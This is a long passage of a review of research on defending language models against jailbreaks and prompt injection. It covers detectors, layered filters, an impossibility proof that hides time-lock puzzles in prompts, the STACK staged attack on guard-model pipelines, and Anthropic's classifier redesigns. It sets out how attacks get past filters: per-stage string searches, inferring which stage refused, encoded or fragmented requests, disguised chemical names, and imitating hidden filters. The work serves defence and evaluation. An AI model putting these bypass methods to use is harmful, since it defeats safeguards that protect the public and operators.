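Some of the 12 defenses add instructions to the prompt, and some retrain the model. Others are stand-alone detectors, or checks that rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One such check, MELON, runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material the model read as containing an injection. On one open model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95%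 when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

### Four stand-alone detectors

Three of the four detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an assistant reads emails, calendars and files that may contain injected instructions. The attacker was a program that used a language model to write an injection, then revised it based on the responses of the assistant and the detector, including the detector's confidence score. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

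With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the results were as follows.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard looked perfect in the static test and was still the strongest of the four under adaptive attack. But the assistant completed only about half as many of its user's tasks with PIGuard as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to produce an acceptable number of false alarms.

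Each of these tests already involved two models, since an injection had to get past the detector and then persuade the assistant. The search succeeded less often when the assistant was more resistant. With GPT-5 Mini as the assistant, it succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. PromptGuard and Protect AI did not lower the rate. Nasr and colleagues think that a larger search budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too. People did better than the search program. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in each.

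Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem", and that their attacks work "even when multiple guardrails are combined". But they give no figures for such combinations, and say elsewhere that they evaluated each defence in isolation. Their results are therefore much better evidence about single detectors than about stacks. They also concede that detectors are easy to deploy and block some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all.

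### A layered defence against ten attempts

A year later, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) did measure a combination. Its first design was a kind of cascade. A classifier scored each request, and only the requests it flagged got further protection, to limit false refusals for ordinary users. In a test on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, the classifier cleared 116 (39%) and passed them to a model with no other defence. Those 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks. The later stages couldn't have prevented this, because a cascade's later stages never receive the requests that the first one clears.

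They removed the gate and applied two layers to every request. The input layer uses Spotlighting to mark the user's message as data, then reminds the model of its safety obligations. In the output layer, the model re-reads its answer without the conversation that led to it. If the model finds the answer harmful, the system replaces it with a refusal. Because the same model writes and checks the answer, the two runs are likely to share some blind spots.

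The attacker was another small language model, which had no access to the weights or to information about which defence it faced. It wrote a request, was given the reply and whether the attack had succeeded, and tried again up to ten times. The table compares this attacker with the static test, in which each HarmBench prompt was tried once. The last column gives the false refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

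| Model and defence | One fixed try | Ten adaptive tries | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
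| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Qwen, the layers prevented 71% of the successes in the static test but only 39% when the attacker had ten tries, though that still lowered the attacker's success rate by 29 percentage points. A developer who saw only the static result would expect about one in ten harmful requests to get an answer, but a mildly persistent attacker got answers to nearly one in two. The layers did better on Llama, where they prevented 82% of successes in the static test and 75% in the adaptive one. Even there, their advantage over the self-reminder alone was too small to rule out chance.

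The static test can also lead a developer to pick the wrong defence. On Llama, Spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good against fixed prompts, but the adaptive attacker beat Spotlighting almost twice as often as it beat the self-reminder.

Is the attacker learning from the replies, or just getting more chances? To find out, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the Qwen test on 100 requests and hid the replies, so the attacker knew only that each try had failed. It still succeeded on 41 requests against the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the static test. Most of the increase therefore came from extra chances. If every try had the static success rate of 9.7% and all were independent, ten tries would succeed with probability

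1 − (1 − 0.097)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 64%

The actual figure was 45%, which suggests that some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative would add little protection. That may hold for an attacker with ten tries, but feedback from refusals helps an attacker more in a longer search, such as a staged attack.

Most of the protection came from the output check. On Qwen, the input layer alone would have let 18.3% of the static attacks through, barely better than Spotlighting's 20.3%, and the output check reduced this to 9.7%. But the input layer caused most of the layered system's refusals of harmless prompts. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An output check alone might keep much of the protection with fewer false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test one against the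 adaptive attacker.

Unlike McKenzie and colleagues, they didn't adjust the defences to the same false refusal rate, so the comparison favours the layered defence. On Qwen, the self-reminder reduced adaptive attack success by 11.7 points for each percentage point of false refusals it added, while the full layered defence reduced it by only 2.9 points.

### Whether text layers fail together

Bayoumi and colleagues argue that input defences share a weakness, because each relies on the model obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. As evidence, they report that 73% of the requests that got past Spotlighting on Qwen also got past the self-reminder. But the self-reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so much of this overlap would be expected even if the defences had no shared weakness. The attacker also wrote new wording for each defence, so although both often failed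 on the same requests, a single wording might not have beaten both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to separate these questions. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, and attacked each safeguard with a method adapted to it. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. To measure this effect, they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on largely the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards differed from this level by more than the uncertainty in the data. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards cover each other's gaps, but its margins of error are too wide to rule that out.

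A guard model reduced attack success from 74% to 3%, another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. One of those five was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was good at telling plainly harmful requests from harmless ones but blocked none of the attacks. The guard model was less effective against a second attack method, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. This method got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

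The complete stack also performed worse than calculations based on its separate parts predicted. More attacks got through than expected wherever the data allowed a comparison, and the system refused 83% of harmless test requests instead of the predicted 60%. Such predictions can fail partly because the layers run in sequence, so a layer that alters the prompt changes what the next one receives.

*DefenseComposer* shows that such interactions can badly impair an assistant that uses tools. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 65 stacks from 13 defences against prompt injection and ran them on AgentDojo. Without defences, the assistant completed 80% of its harmless tasks, and fixed attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. With a stack of two defences, one marking the boundaries of outside text and one restricting which tools the assistant could use, attack success fell to 0.4% and the assistant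 still completed 77.5% of tasks. With a stack of four, no attacks succeeded, but the assistant completed only 5% of tasks.

When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each whole stack, the attacks succeeded 8% of the time against both stacks. The longer stack therefore completed fewer tasks without resisting these attacks any better. In 30 of the 38 failures they examined, the defences had interfered with each other. For example, one defence might remove document text that the next needed as evidence that an action was legitimate. Fixing how the defences passed material to one another raised task completion from 5% to 35%.

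The 8% may not be the most an attacker could achieve, because even the automated search in this study had at most five attempts per task, while the search against the four detectors had up to 800 queries. But the comparison between the two stacks does test the claim about stacking that Nasr and colleagues made without giving numbers, and it supports that claim in this one case.

### Unfamiliar prompts and panels of judges

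A guard model can fail even when nobody adapts an attack to it, because a request is unlike its training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as business or research. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranked seventh overall but had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and so did better than Qwen3Guard on the new prompts.

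One explanation is that some guard models saw the published prompts during training, but Young couldn't prove this. Young also wrote the new prompts, and with only 145 of them the margin of error is about eight points. The published set includes hundreds of harmless prompts, while 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful, so a guard that approves almost everything will score worse on the new set even if it recognises new attacks as well as old ones. This seems to explain nearly all of the 26-point gap for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B. It doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's gap, because Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful published prompts.

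Young also found that adding a guard can introduce a new failure. In 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, two of the guard models answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. In most products the user would never see this text, but software that expects a verdict must still handle responses that don't give one.

Would a panel of guards do better on varied prompts? Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested this for GovTech, the agency that runs a shared filter for Singapore's public-service chatbots. They used 770 harmless prompts, mostly awkward ones from real traffic, and 159 attacks. Five general-purpose language models acted as judges, and the ensemble flagged a prompt when the weighted average of their scores passed a threshold. Le and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score,

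F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged prompts that really were attacks and R is the share of attacks that the system flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Judges | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.880 |
| Two | 0.896 |
| Three | 0.901 |
| Four | 0.899 |

The best panel of three made roughly seven fewer mistakes than the best single judge on the 929 prompts. Many panels did worse than their best member, and every panel of four did worse than the best panel of three drawn from its members. The choice of detector mattered far more than the number of detectors. PromptGuard and Protect AI, two of the small detectors in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, scored 0.23 and 0.35 on the same prompts, while every single judge scored above 0.8. The judges took between 1.4 and 5.9 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.04 seconds for the small detectors.

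This static test used attacks that a program had adapted to the chatbots, not to the judges, so the modest gain doesn't show how well a panel would resist someone trying to fool all its members.

### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

Operators want filters to be fast and cheap to run, so a filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that this gap makes a complete defence impossible. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

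The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. The creator multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, picks a random number r, and locks the message with

key = r<sup>(2<sup>t</sup>)</sup> mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only r and n has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Because each step needs the result of the one before, extra computers don't help. The creator, who knows p and q, can first replace the exponent 2<sup>t</sup> by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short. With the toy values p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the long way takes ten squarings. The shortcut replaces 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 by 4 and gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 immediately.

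The locked message looks like random digits, so a filter might flag it. Ball and colleagues therefore hide it in the random choices that a language model makes when it writes. The digits determine which word comes next wherever several would do, producing a prompt that looks ordinary and harmless. The model in the proof can recover the digits from the wording, solve the puzzle and carry out the hidden request. A filter that runs for far fewer than t steps can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

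The result still applies when more filters of the same kind are added. A hundred small filters running side by side fail just as one does, because nobody can split the squarings among several computers.

The theorem depends on four main assumptions, some more realistic than others.

- **Time-lock puzzles exist.** Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed this one in 1996, and it depends on there being no faster way to do the squarings. A large quantum computer would break it, but newer puzzles use problems that may withstand one.
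- **The filter is much weaker than the model.** This is usually true of commercial filters, but it is the operator's choice. A filter as powerful as the model falls outside the theorem, though it may cost as much to run.
- **The filter can't see inside the model.** An outside company's filter can't, but a developer can build one that reads the model's internal activity.
- **The model opens the puzzle and obeys it.** Ball and colleagues built a model for the proof that does this, and they call its behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological". Developers have no reason to build an ordinary chatbot that recovers hidden digits from the wording of a prompt.

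The fourth assumption is the furthest from practice. The theorem rules out a low-compute filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model, but a low-compute filter might still work well for a particular one. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that safety needs at least as many resources as capability. That is fair if the goal is a guarantee, but the proof doesn't show how often a filter with fewer resources would fail against real attackers.

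A simpler version of the problem occurs in real products. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a follow-up experiment in which researchers disguised requests with a simple code. The filters around Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok couldn't decode the requests and let them through, and the models decoded and answered them. Ball and colleagues found that Llama Guard, an open guard model, missed 34% of a set of known jailbreaks in plain text, and between 66% and 88% when they encoded the same prompts in five simple ways. Unlike the prompts in the proof, encoded text looks odd, so an operator could block whatever the filter can't read, though this would cause some extra false refusals.

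Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that read the model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only when the harm can't be recognised from the answer in the time the filter has. Their example is a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They acknowledge that such a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is less of an obstacle to a filter that looks for readable weapons instructions.

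## An open pipeline of guard models attacked one stage at a time

Companies keep most details of their filters secret, so McKenzie and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute used public models to build a pipeline that resembles the commercial ones. They first tried ordinary jailbreaks on it, then a staged attack designed to get past one component at a time. They released the work in 2025 and presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026.

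### The pipeline

The main model was Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. An input filter checked each question before it reached the main model, and an output filter checked the finished answer before the user saw it. Either filter could block the exchange. Each version of the pipeline used one guard model for both filters, and it was always smaller than the main model.

McKenzie and colleagues ran 4,000 harmless queries through each pipeline and set the thresholds so that the two filters together refused 15%, split as evenly as possible between them. This made the filters very strict. In the best pipeline, the input filter blocked any question it rated more than 4.7% likely to be harmful, and the output filter blocked any answer it rated above 1.1%. Some of the harmless queries came from a collection that models often refuse by mistake, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would probably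 have been below 15%.

The output filter received only the answer, so wording designed to get past the input filter couldn't affect it directly. The alternative was a transcript filter, which checks the question and the answer together.

A filter that reads only the answer can miss answers that are harmful only in context. The hours when a house is empty, for example, are fine to give a plumber but not a burglar. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem by focusing on questions whose answers would be dangerous in any context, and they expect commercial pipelines to include transcript filters for the ambiguous cases. Some newer designs, such as the "exchange classifiers" described in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), judge the whole conversation.

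### Ordinary attacks against six filters

The questions came from two collections, StrongREJECT and ClearHarm. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests on many subjects, including fraud, violence and disinformation. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, argue that many requests in such collections have innocent versions. For example, one StrongREJECT prompt asks for a program that posts hate speech automatically. Without the word "hate", it becomes an acceptable programming question, and the answer is almost as useful to someone who wanted the original program. An attack that rephrases requests can therefore seem more effective than it is. ClearHarm has 179 questions about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, chosen because a model should refuse them however the user words them.

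A separate language model judged the answers. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer wasn't a refusal and got full marks for being both specific and convincing.

The three ordinary attacks did not take the filters into account. The first rephrased the question persuasively, up to 40 times. The second rewrote it and hid it inside an ordinary-looking task, and the third randomly changed its spelling and capitalization. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one attempt succeeded.

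| Filter model | StrongREJECT, persuasion | ClearHarm, persuasion | ClearHarm, rewriting | ClearHarm, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3, prompted | 33% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

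The first four filters are purpose-built guard models. The last two are general-purpose language models that McKenzie and colleagues turned into filters by giving them written instructions, without further training. Gemma 2 did best in every column, beating even ShieldGemma, which Google had made by training the same Gemma 2 model to recognise harmful content.

However, the instructions suited the test well. They told the filter to ignore any role or reason the user gave, and one of their two worked examples was a dangerous question disguised as an academic exercise, the sort of disguise the persuasion attack relies on. The purpose-built models were trained for broader definitions of harm, so the comparison partly measures how closely each filter's instructions or training matched these attacks.

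With no filters, all three attacks did better on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, although Hollinsworth and colleagues describe ClearHarm as the harder collection for attackers. The persuasion attack also did better on ClearHarm against WildGuard and both versions of Llama Guard. ClearHarm was harder for that attack only when the filters were good at recognising weapons questions.

### The staged attack

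Gemma 2 had stopped the persuasion attack on all 179 ClearHarm questions, so McKenzie and colleagues targeted the Gemma 2 pipeline with their own attack, STACK. The attacker couldn't see any weights or scores and could query only the whole pipeline, but could tell from a refusal which stage had produced it.

The attack has a separate part for each component. The researchers reused the persuasion method for the main model because it already worked there. For the input filter, they ran an automated search for a string that would make harmful questions pass as harmless. They ran a second search for a string that would do the same for harmful answers. The output filter doesn't receive the user's message, so the attacker has to get the main model to include the second string in its answer. Hiding the question from the output filter therefore gave less protection than it seems to, because the attacker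 could still influence the answer.

The attacker could tell which stage had refused a request, and so could keep a string that got past the input filter even when the output filter still blocked the answer. The total work was therefore the sum of the work for each stage, not the product. Whether a single question got through was a coarse measure of progress, so the search tried each candidate string on a batch of questions and counted how many got through.

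The attack could greatly lower the filters' estimates of harm. For one question about chemical weapons, the input filter's estimated probability of harm fell from 99.98% for the persuasively worded version to 1.4% once the attack was complete. The output filter's estimate for the answer fell from 99.6% to 0.2%.

The best of four finished versions of the attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm questions, with 40 rephrasings allowed per question. Picking the best version is realistic, since a real attacker would do the same. The two strings were universal, so an attacker who had them needed only new rephrasings for each new question.

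McKenzie and colleagues write that knowing which layer had blocked a query "was critical to STACK's effectiveness". This is plausible, but they didn't run the same search without that information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 71% depended on it.

### What the attack cost

Developing the attack took 507 hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or about $1,000 at the cloud prices of the time. The search against the output filter took 436 of those hours, because the main model had to write an answer for every attempt. The total leaves out the considerable cost of earlier experiments to get the search working.

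McKenzie and colleagues don't give the number of queries, but their settings imply about 260,000 for each run against the input filter and roughly 12 million for all 80 runs against both filters. They ran the target on their own machines, so the $1,000 includes the cost of answering these queries. Someone attacking a commercial service would pay that service's prices and have to send a very large number of harmful queries without losing their account.

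A second version of the attack avoided most of this. McKenzie and colleagues developed the strings on a stand-in pipeline, whose filters were Qwen3 models with much simpler instructions, and then used the strings on the Gemma 2 pipeline. They could see the stand-in filters' scores, which made the search far cheaper, at 15 H100 hours or about $30.

| Attack on the Gemma 2 pipeline | ClearHarm success | H100 hours to develop | Queries to the target during development | Queries per question afterwards |
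|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion alone | 0% | None | None | Up to 40 |
| Staged | 71% | 507 | About 12 million | Up to 40 |
| Staged, developed on a stand-in | 33% | 15 | Only to choose the best strings | Up to 40 |

An operator who looks for suspicious volumes of queries would have much less to notice in the last case. But the 33% doesn't quite show what an attacker could do to a sealed pipeline, because McKenzie and colleagues saved time by testing strings on the target's individual filters to choose the best ones, which an outsider couldn't do. They point out that an attacker could instead test pairs of strings on the whole pipeline. Ten strings for each filter make 100 pairs, so trying every pair 40 times on one question would take 4,000 queries, far fewer than 12 million, though one question might not be enough to identify the best pair.

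### How the parts of an attack interfere

The pipeline still gave some protection against the staged attack. The best staged attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm questions, while simple persuasion succeeded on 99% when there were no filters.

Most of this difference seems to come from parts of the attack interfering with each other. When McKenzie and colleagues ran the staged attack on the main model with no filters, it did worse than persuasion alone, and adding the filters reduced its success only slightly further. The extra text that fools the filters also distracts the main model, whose answers became less helpful or wandered off the subject. An attack against several layers has to work on all of them with one message, and each added part can weaken the others.

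It is uncertain how long this benefit would last. The searches mostly targeted each filter without checking whether the main model's answer was still useful, but McKenzie and colleagues expect future versions could add that check. They mention a concurrent attack, DualBreach, that already optimises one prompt against a filter and the main model together, as the image attackers did with their joint loss functions.

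A different kind of filter, one that measures how improbable a piece of text is, might also have made the attack harder, because the strings in the staged attack look like scrambled fragments of sentences. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that such a filter blocked every prompt that ended in one particular machine-made string, but none of 100 prompts made from fluent sentences. A filter like this could force an attacker to search for natural-looking text, which may be harder to find and may interfere with the main model in other ways, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who found such text.

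### Would the proposed remedies work?

McKenzie and colleagues recommend three changes to pipelines but didn't test any of them. Other research gives some idea of how well the changes would work.

The system could make all refusals look alike by having the main model write the refusal whenever a filter blocks a query. The attacker then can't tell which stage blocked the query, which the staged search depends on. If the filters also fail independently and the attacker has nowhere else to practise, the attacker must again get past every stage at once, and the effort multiplies across stages again.

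An attacker may still work out which stage stopped a query. Someone with a reliable jailbreak for the main model can assume that most of the remaining refusals come from the filters. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, broke commercial filters by learning only whether a filter had flagged each query, though truly identical refusals would reveal even less than that. Identical refusals also conflict with showing answers as the model writes them, because an answer that stops halfway shows that the query got past the input filter.

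If the input filter blocks a question immediately, the quick reply reveals which filter blocked it, even if all refusals are worded the same. The system could hide this by sending the question through the main model and the output filter anyway and discarding the result, but this wastes computing power on every blocked question.

It also doesn't hide everything. A main model that declines a question writes a sentence or two, while a jailbroken one may write several pages. If the system discards those pages and sends a refusal, the long wait suggests that a filter blocked the answer. In their plain-language summary, McKenzie and colleagues ask for consistent response times, which is a stricter requirement.

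Delaying replies might achieve this with less computation. *Mirage* (2026) deals with another timing leak, in which a fast reply shows that a service has recently processed the same text for somebody else. Its defence keeps the saved work but delays the reply to look like a slow one. A pipeline could similarly delay its refusals without generating answers nobody will read, but their timing would have to resemble that of real refusals from the main model.

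Keeping the filters unlike any public model is meant to defend against attacks developed on a stand-in. McKenzie and colleagues suggest training filters on private data or building them from an unreleased model, and not offering the same filters as a separate service. In their own test, though, the stand-in and the target used models from different companies, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, and gave their filters different instructions, yet the attack still worked on a third of the questions. Avoiding near-copies is therefore not enough, and they didn't measure how much a privately trained filter would help.

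Attackers can also learn about a hidden filter from the outside. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, identified which of four open guard models a system was using, with perfect accuracy in several scenarios. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) trained imitations of the filters in ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by observing the systems' answers. Training an imitation takes queries, so keeping a filter private at least reduces the stand-in attack's advantage of needing very few queries.

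Only the first two remedies can make the attacker's effort multiply across stages again, and both are needed because either wording or timing can reveal which stage blocked a request. Keeping the filters private doesn't multiply the effort by itself, but if an attacker can work on a copy of each filter separately, hiding the stages in the real pipeline no longer helps much.

### Limits of the experiment

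The main results cover one target model, Qwen3-14B, and only questions about weapons. McKenzie and colleagues repeated the staged attack on a larger Qwen3 model, a Llama model and a Gemma model, and on the StrongREJECT questions. The attack seemed slightly more effective on the Qwen models, but the best version succeeded on more than 30% of questions in every case. They also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. All the questions were in English.

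The filters were also small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, and probably weaker than commercial ones. A staged search needs at least a few early attempts to get through, because otherwise there is no way to rank one string above another. Davies and colleagues argue that almost every attempt fails against the strongest commercial filters, so a search like this is close to random guessing. The 71% therefore can't be used as an estimate for those systems.

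The output filter in this pipeline checked the answer only once it was complete. Many services show the answer as the model writes it, so their filters have to check it piece by piece. Such a filter would have stopped the attack developed on the stand-in, which put its string at the end of the answer, because the filter would have checked the harmful part before reaching the string. McKenzie and colleagues couldn't get a string at the beginning to carry over from the stand-in. But a piece-by-piece filter may let the opening lines through before it blocks the rest, and an attacker could collect such openings over many queries and assemble much of the answer from them.

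## The classifiers around Claude, and what each redesign gained

McKenzie and colleagues had to build their pipeline from public models, whereas Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tested its own filters. It paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks and published how often they succeeded against four successive designs. The testers could see each failure and change their approach, so they were adaptive attackers. The results are the strongest evidence so far that combining models can make a system harder to attack, although the best figure depends on a single successful attack.

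### Two classifiers that each read one side

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first design, which put two guard models around Claude. The input classifier read the user's message. The output classifier read the answer as Claude wrote it and estimated after each token whether the finished answer would be harmful, so it could stop an answer partway through.

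The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many example questions and answers. The developers add translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak, then train the classifiers on the result. When a new kind of attack appears, they can edit the list and retrain.

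The two classifiers depended on each other. The output classifier wasn't given the question, so it could miss an answer written in a private code. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block messages in which a user tries to set up such a code with the model.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and none succeeded. One report looked like a success but depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

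Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, gives the results of a public challenge in February 2025. For a week, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a fully universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The four shared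 $55,000.

The 3,700 hours are all participants' time combined, so we can't tell from them how long the winning attack took. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas during a real attack it could investigate suspicious users and retrain the classifiers.

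### One classifier that reads both sides

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a retrained version of the two-classifier design and three successors. Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk weakness" if it got answers to at least six, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

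| Design | High-risk weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe joined to a classifier | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate fell most at the first step, when Anthropic replaced two classifiers with one. Further testing had found two weaknesses in the original pair. In one type of attack, the user scattered innocent-looking fragments of a harmful question through a long message and had Claude put them back together, which got past the input classifier. In the other, Claude wrote its answer in disguised terms, such as harmless names for dangerous chemicals, which got past the output classifier.

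Suppose a message and an answer are each harmless in most conversations but harmful together. To stop the pair, a filter that reads only messages or only answers has to block its half of the pair wherever it appears, which means refusing many harmless requests. A filter that reads both can block only the combination.

The new "exchange classifier" checks the user's message first, then repeatedly rechecks the whole conversation as the answer grows. It needed no special training because Cunningham and colleagues used the existing input classifier on the whole conversation. Four of the 13 high-risk weaknesses in the two-classifier design were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find, according to the people who found them. Testers found one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

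Context may not explain the whole improvement. The new design also used a larger model to read the answers, which is why it needed 50% more computation. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test two separate classifiers of the larger size, so part of the gain may come from the stronger model. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude, though they expect this to matter little, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mostly on the classifiers. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so the comparison was fair on false refusals.

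The exchange classifier reads the user's wording while it judges the answer, so it lacks the isolation that McKenzie and colleagues built into their output filter. In Anthropic's tests, the extra context seems to have helped more than the isolation. An operator could have both by adding an output-only classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier alone.

### A cascade to cut the cost

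The third design was a cascade, with a small exchange classifier in front of a larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some computing power but leads to a refusal only if the large one also flags the exchange, so Cunningham and colleagues could make the small one sensitive enough to flag about 10% of traffic.

If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the small one about a third as much, the average cost is

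1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

or 43% of what it would cost to run the large classifier on everything. In all, the third design cost 5.4 times less than the second, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated large classifier alone. The newer model therefore saved more than the cascade did.

A cascade like this can't be more robust than its large classifier alone. The system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them, as happened in Bayoumi and colleagues' first design. Anthropic reduced this risk by setting its small classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and testers found high-risk weaknesses at almost the same rate as before.

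Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. This also applies to the fourth design, because its published results come from a bounty too.

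### A probe that reads the model's internal activity

The fourth design replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which it uses to work out what to write next. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

p<sub>t</sub> = σ(w · a<sub>t</sub> + b)

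Here a<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total, known as a logit, into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations in each, and a probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

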